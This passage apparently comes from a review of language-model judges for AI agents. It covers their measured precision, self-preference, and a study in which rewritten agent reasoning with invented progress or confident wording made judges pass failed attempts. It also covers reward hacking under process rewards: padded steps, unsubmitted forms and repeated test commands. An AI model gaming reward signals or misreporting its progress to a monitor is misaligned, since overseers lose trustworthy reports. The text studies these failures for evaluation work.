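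| | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Benchmark's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, while the judge put Qwen slightly ahead. The judge overrated Qwen by 19 points and GPT-4o by 8. The benchmark's rules made the same ranking error, but because they missed more of GPT-4o's successes than of Qwen's. Each agent had at most 100 tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

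*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tests whether a comparison between two conditions is reliable by adding the possible errors in their measured rates. If each rate could be off by five points, the difference between them could be off by ten. The paper reports differences of 2.3, 7.0 and 16.7 points, and with that much error only the largest is sure to keep its direction.

### What published checks have measured

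Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on whether an attempt had succeeded, and none had an overall precision above 70%. The best, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. It passed 83.1% of the real successes. The benchmarks' own rules were more precise, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent wrote a full sentence instead of just "Acadia National Park".

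Judging whether an agent succeeded is more about the outcome than the process. Lù and colleagues also asked a judge built on GPT-4o mini about the process, including whether agents had taken unnecessary actions with possible side effects, such as buying unwanted products. Its precision was between 6.5% and 7.2%, depending on what it could see, so only about one flag in fourteen was correct. The same judge was much better at detecting agents stuck in a loop, with a precision of 78% to 93%, though it missed many of the loops. A judge's performance on one behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

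These models are old, and current ones are probably better judges. In the study of corrupt success, Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge. Besides reading the 131 flagged airline cases, they checked 150 randomly chosen assessments by hand and confirmed 89% of them. They also compared the agent's actions with the answer key for 238 flags of unnecessary or forbidden actions. In 90% of these, the agent had done something the key did not list. This last check is weaker than it looks because the judge had also seen the key. Some of the airline keys were wrong, and a wrong key could cause the same error in both the judgement and the check.

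These checks cover violations that the judge reported, so they measure precision. Cao and colleagues do not estimate in their main text how many violations the judge missed. They could have done so by reading the roughly 165 airline passes that the judge had cleared, which is not many more than the 131 cases they did read.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so the violations it missed could distort the comparison of models. Schultzberg mentions self-preference, a documented tendency of language models to favour their own text, as one reason a judge's accuracy might differ between agents. If GPT-5 caught only 60% of its own violations and 90% of Kimi's, the confirmed cases would imply that about 42% of GPT-5's airline passes and 39% of Kimi's were corrupt, instead of the published 27% and 38%. Mistral would still come last, since about 75% of its passes were corrupt even if the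 judge missed nothing.

There is no evidence that GPT-5 favoured itself. In the WebArena results, GPT-4o overrated its own attempts by about as much as Claude's and by much less than Qwen's. But a second judge from another company would have been an easy precaution.

In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) examined whether a judge model favoured long or complicated runs when it scored agents in a competition on industrial maintenance tasks. Across 56 trajectories, success correlated negatively with the number of tokens (−0.39), the number of steps (−0.36) and the variety of tool use (−0.43). They conclude that the judge was not biased.

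The test can't rule out a bias towards long runs, because the success label appears to be the judge's own and Patel and colleagues mention no human labels to compare it with. Suppose 80% of short runs and 20% of long runs really succeed, and the judge passes all of these, plus a quarter of the failed long runs and none of the failed short ones. It then passes 80% of short runs and 40% of long ones. Shorter runs still appear more successful, even though all the judge's mistakes favour long runs. To detect such a bias, an evaluator has to compare the judge's errors on long and short runs, which requires human labels.

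Sometimes the fault lies in the rubric or the software around the judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, the automatic gate meant to stop bad versions from going live caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations it flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

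In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. But its rubric had only three categories: the customer's intent, personalisation and the brand's tone of voice. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. Its scores also had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check.

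The paper's title therefore describes the gate better than it describes the model. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, which doesn't show how many notes were right, so the judge's own error rates remain unknown. They also point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't help when the gate flags nothing, because an agent with 5% bad conversations and one with 50% would both score zero.

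### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

Agents usually write their reasoning before they act, and a judge that reads it may take it as a description of what happened. In one of Lù and colleagues' cases, a customer wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, marked the attempt as successful.

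*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether an agent's stated reasoning can change a judge's verdict, using 800 trajectories from web agents. The researchers rewrote the reasoning but left every action and screenshot as it was, so any change in the verdict had to come from the rewriting. In one trajectory, the agent should have booked a hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge identified the wrong date when it saw the original reasoning, but passed the attempt when the researchers added a claim that the system had confirmed 30 March.

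The experiment covered nine judges and measured how much more often each one passed a failed attempt after the rewriting. Invented progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Confident wording with no new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were more robust, but false claims that the website was misbehaving still added nearly 8 points for each. Judges with similar accuracy on the original trajectories differed a lot in how easily the rewriting changed their verdicts, so ordinary validation would not have found the problem.

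Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helped some models more than others. When that reasoning claimed invented progress, the warning cut the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral. Judges that resisted the manipulation better also tended to miss more real successes.

The researchers supplied the false reasoning themselves, so the main experiment doesn't show how often agents mislead judges on their own. In a smaller test that was closer to ordinary use, two agents built on the same model attempted 50 tasks, and one was instructed to write confidently and play down any problems. Their true success rates were almost the same, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

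An evaluator could hide the agent's reasoning from the judge. This should work for questions that the conversation and tool calls can answer, such as whether the agent charged a card without consent. But the judge would lose important evidence about intent, such as whether the agent knew it was copying an existing fix. Visible reasoning may also become less useful as evidence, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

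### Training agents on process scores

Developers also use judges to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. A reward given only at the end offers little guidance when most attempts fail, so researchers have tried rewarding individual steps. The trained models often produce more of the rewarded steps without doing the task any better.

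In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learned to solve problems in written steps. One version of the reward gave 40% of the weight to the average score of the steps and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. During training, both the reward and the number of steps rose. Padding a solution with easy steps can raise its average. For example, a four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75, and adding six trivial correct steps raises that to 0.9. Under another method, which had no penalty on the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step. The models also learned to exploit a reward based only on the verdict.

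*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training, describes web agents that were rewarded for each useful step and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. If steps were rewarded only when the whole attempt succeeded, an agent that always failed at first would receive no reward and have nothing to learn from. As a compromise, the collection recommends applying safety penalties to every attempt, rewarding progress only when a check of the website's state confirms it, and rewarding efficiency only when the agent reaches the goal.

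*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose judge gave it a process score that rewarded habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After the thirtieth training update, the process score kept rising but the score for the finished task fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. The researchers suspect that it was using up its limited number of steps on the rewarded habits.

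They then phased out the process reward between updates 20 and 30. On three kinds of task, the resulting agent averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for one trained on outcomes alone. Phasing out the reward avoided most of the harm, but the process reward provided almost no benefit on these tasks.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that if a judge rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything in between. The paper adds fixed rules that subtract points for repeated or pointless commands. The rules never add points, so an agent can't earn extra reward by trying to satisfy them.

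Training an agent on a judge's scores can make the judge's measured error rates out of date, because an agent rewarded for the judge's mistakes will produce more of the runs that the judge gets wrong. Developers therefore need people to label new runs as training proceeds and recheck the judge against those labels.

### Who judges the judge?

Kirgis and colleagues consider an objection to their case for reading logs. If graders' mistakes make success rates unreliable, a judge model with a complicated rubric has the same problem. Somebody has to evaluate the judge, and if another model does that, somebody has to evaluate that model too, and so on. Reading logs also costs money that could pay for more tasks.

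They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent can still be a competent judge. They claim only that an imperfect judge provides useful information at a reasonable price, not that judges solve evaluation. The judge needs to read each log only a few times, and they expect to learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

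Their own search for faulty τ-bench tasks gives this reply partial support. They compared two judge models, and Amazon's human reviewers, with their own manual list of 25 faulty tasks out of 50:

| | Tasks flagged | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 64% |
| Amazon's reviewers | 24 | 83% | 80% | 84% |

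Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the manual list on 80% of the tasks, almost as often as Amazon's reviewers did (82%). The judges found nearly every faulty task but also flagged many sound ones. These false flags are acceptable if a person reads every flag, but would be a serious problem if the evaluator deleted all the flagged tasks. The sensitivity figures may be too high, because Kirgis and colleagues made the manual list after seeing an initial set of the judges' results.

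The chain of judges checking other judges can end with a sample of runs that people have labelled, but people disagree too. In AgentRewardBench, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the attempts they both labelled, so one annotator's labels are not reliable enough to distinguish a judge that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. A more precise rubric may help, and so may having several people discuss the hard cases.

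Rare violations are harder to deal with. Suppose a judge's confirmed flags show violations in 1% of runs, and a person then reads 300 unflagged runs and finds no violations. The rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as about 1%, so the judge might be missing half of all violations. Someone would have to read thousands of runs to rule that out.

Planting faults in correct trajectories produces test cases with known answers, without the cost of human labelling. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages each trajectory in one of nine ways, such as giving a tool the wrong value or calling a tool that doesn't exist. An evaluator could similarly insert an unauthorised refund into 200 clean transcripts and count how many the judge flags. This would give a good estimate of the judge's sensitivity to planted refunds, though an agent's own violations may be less conspicuous.
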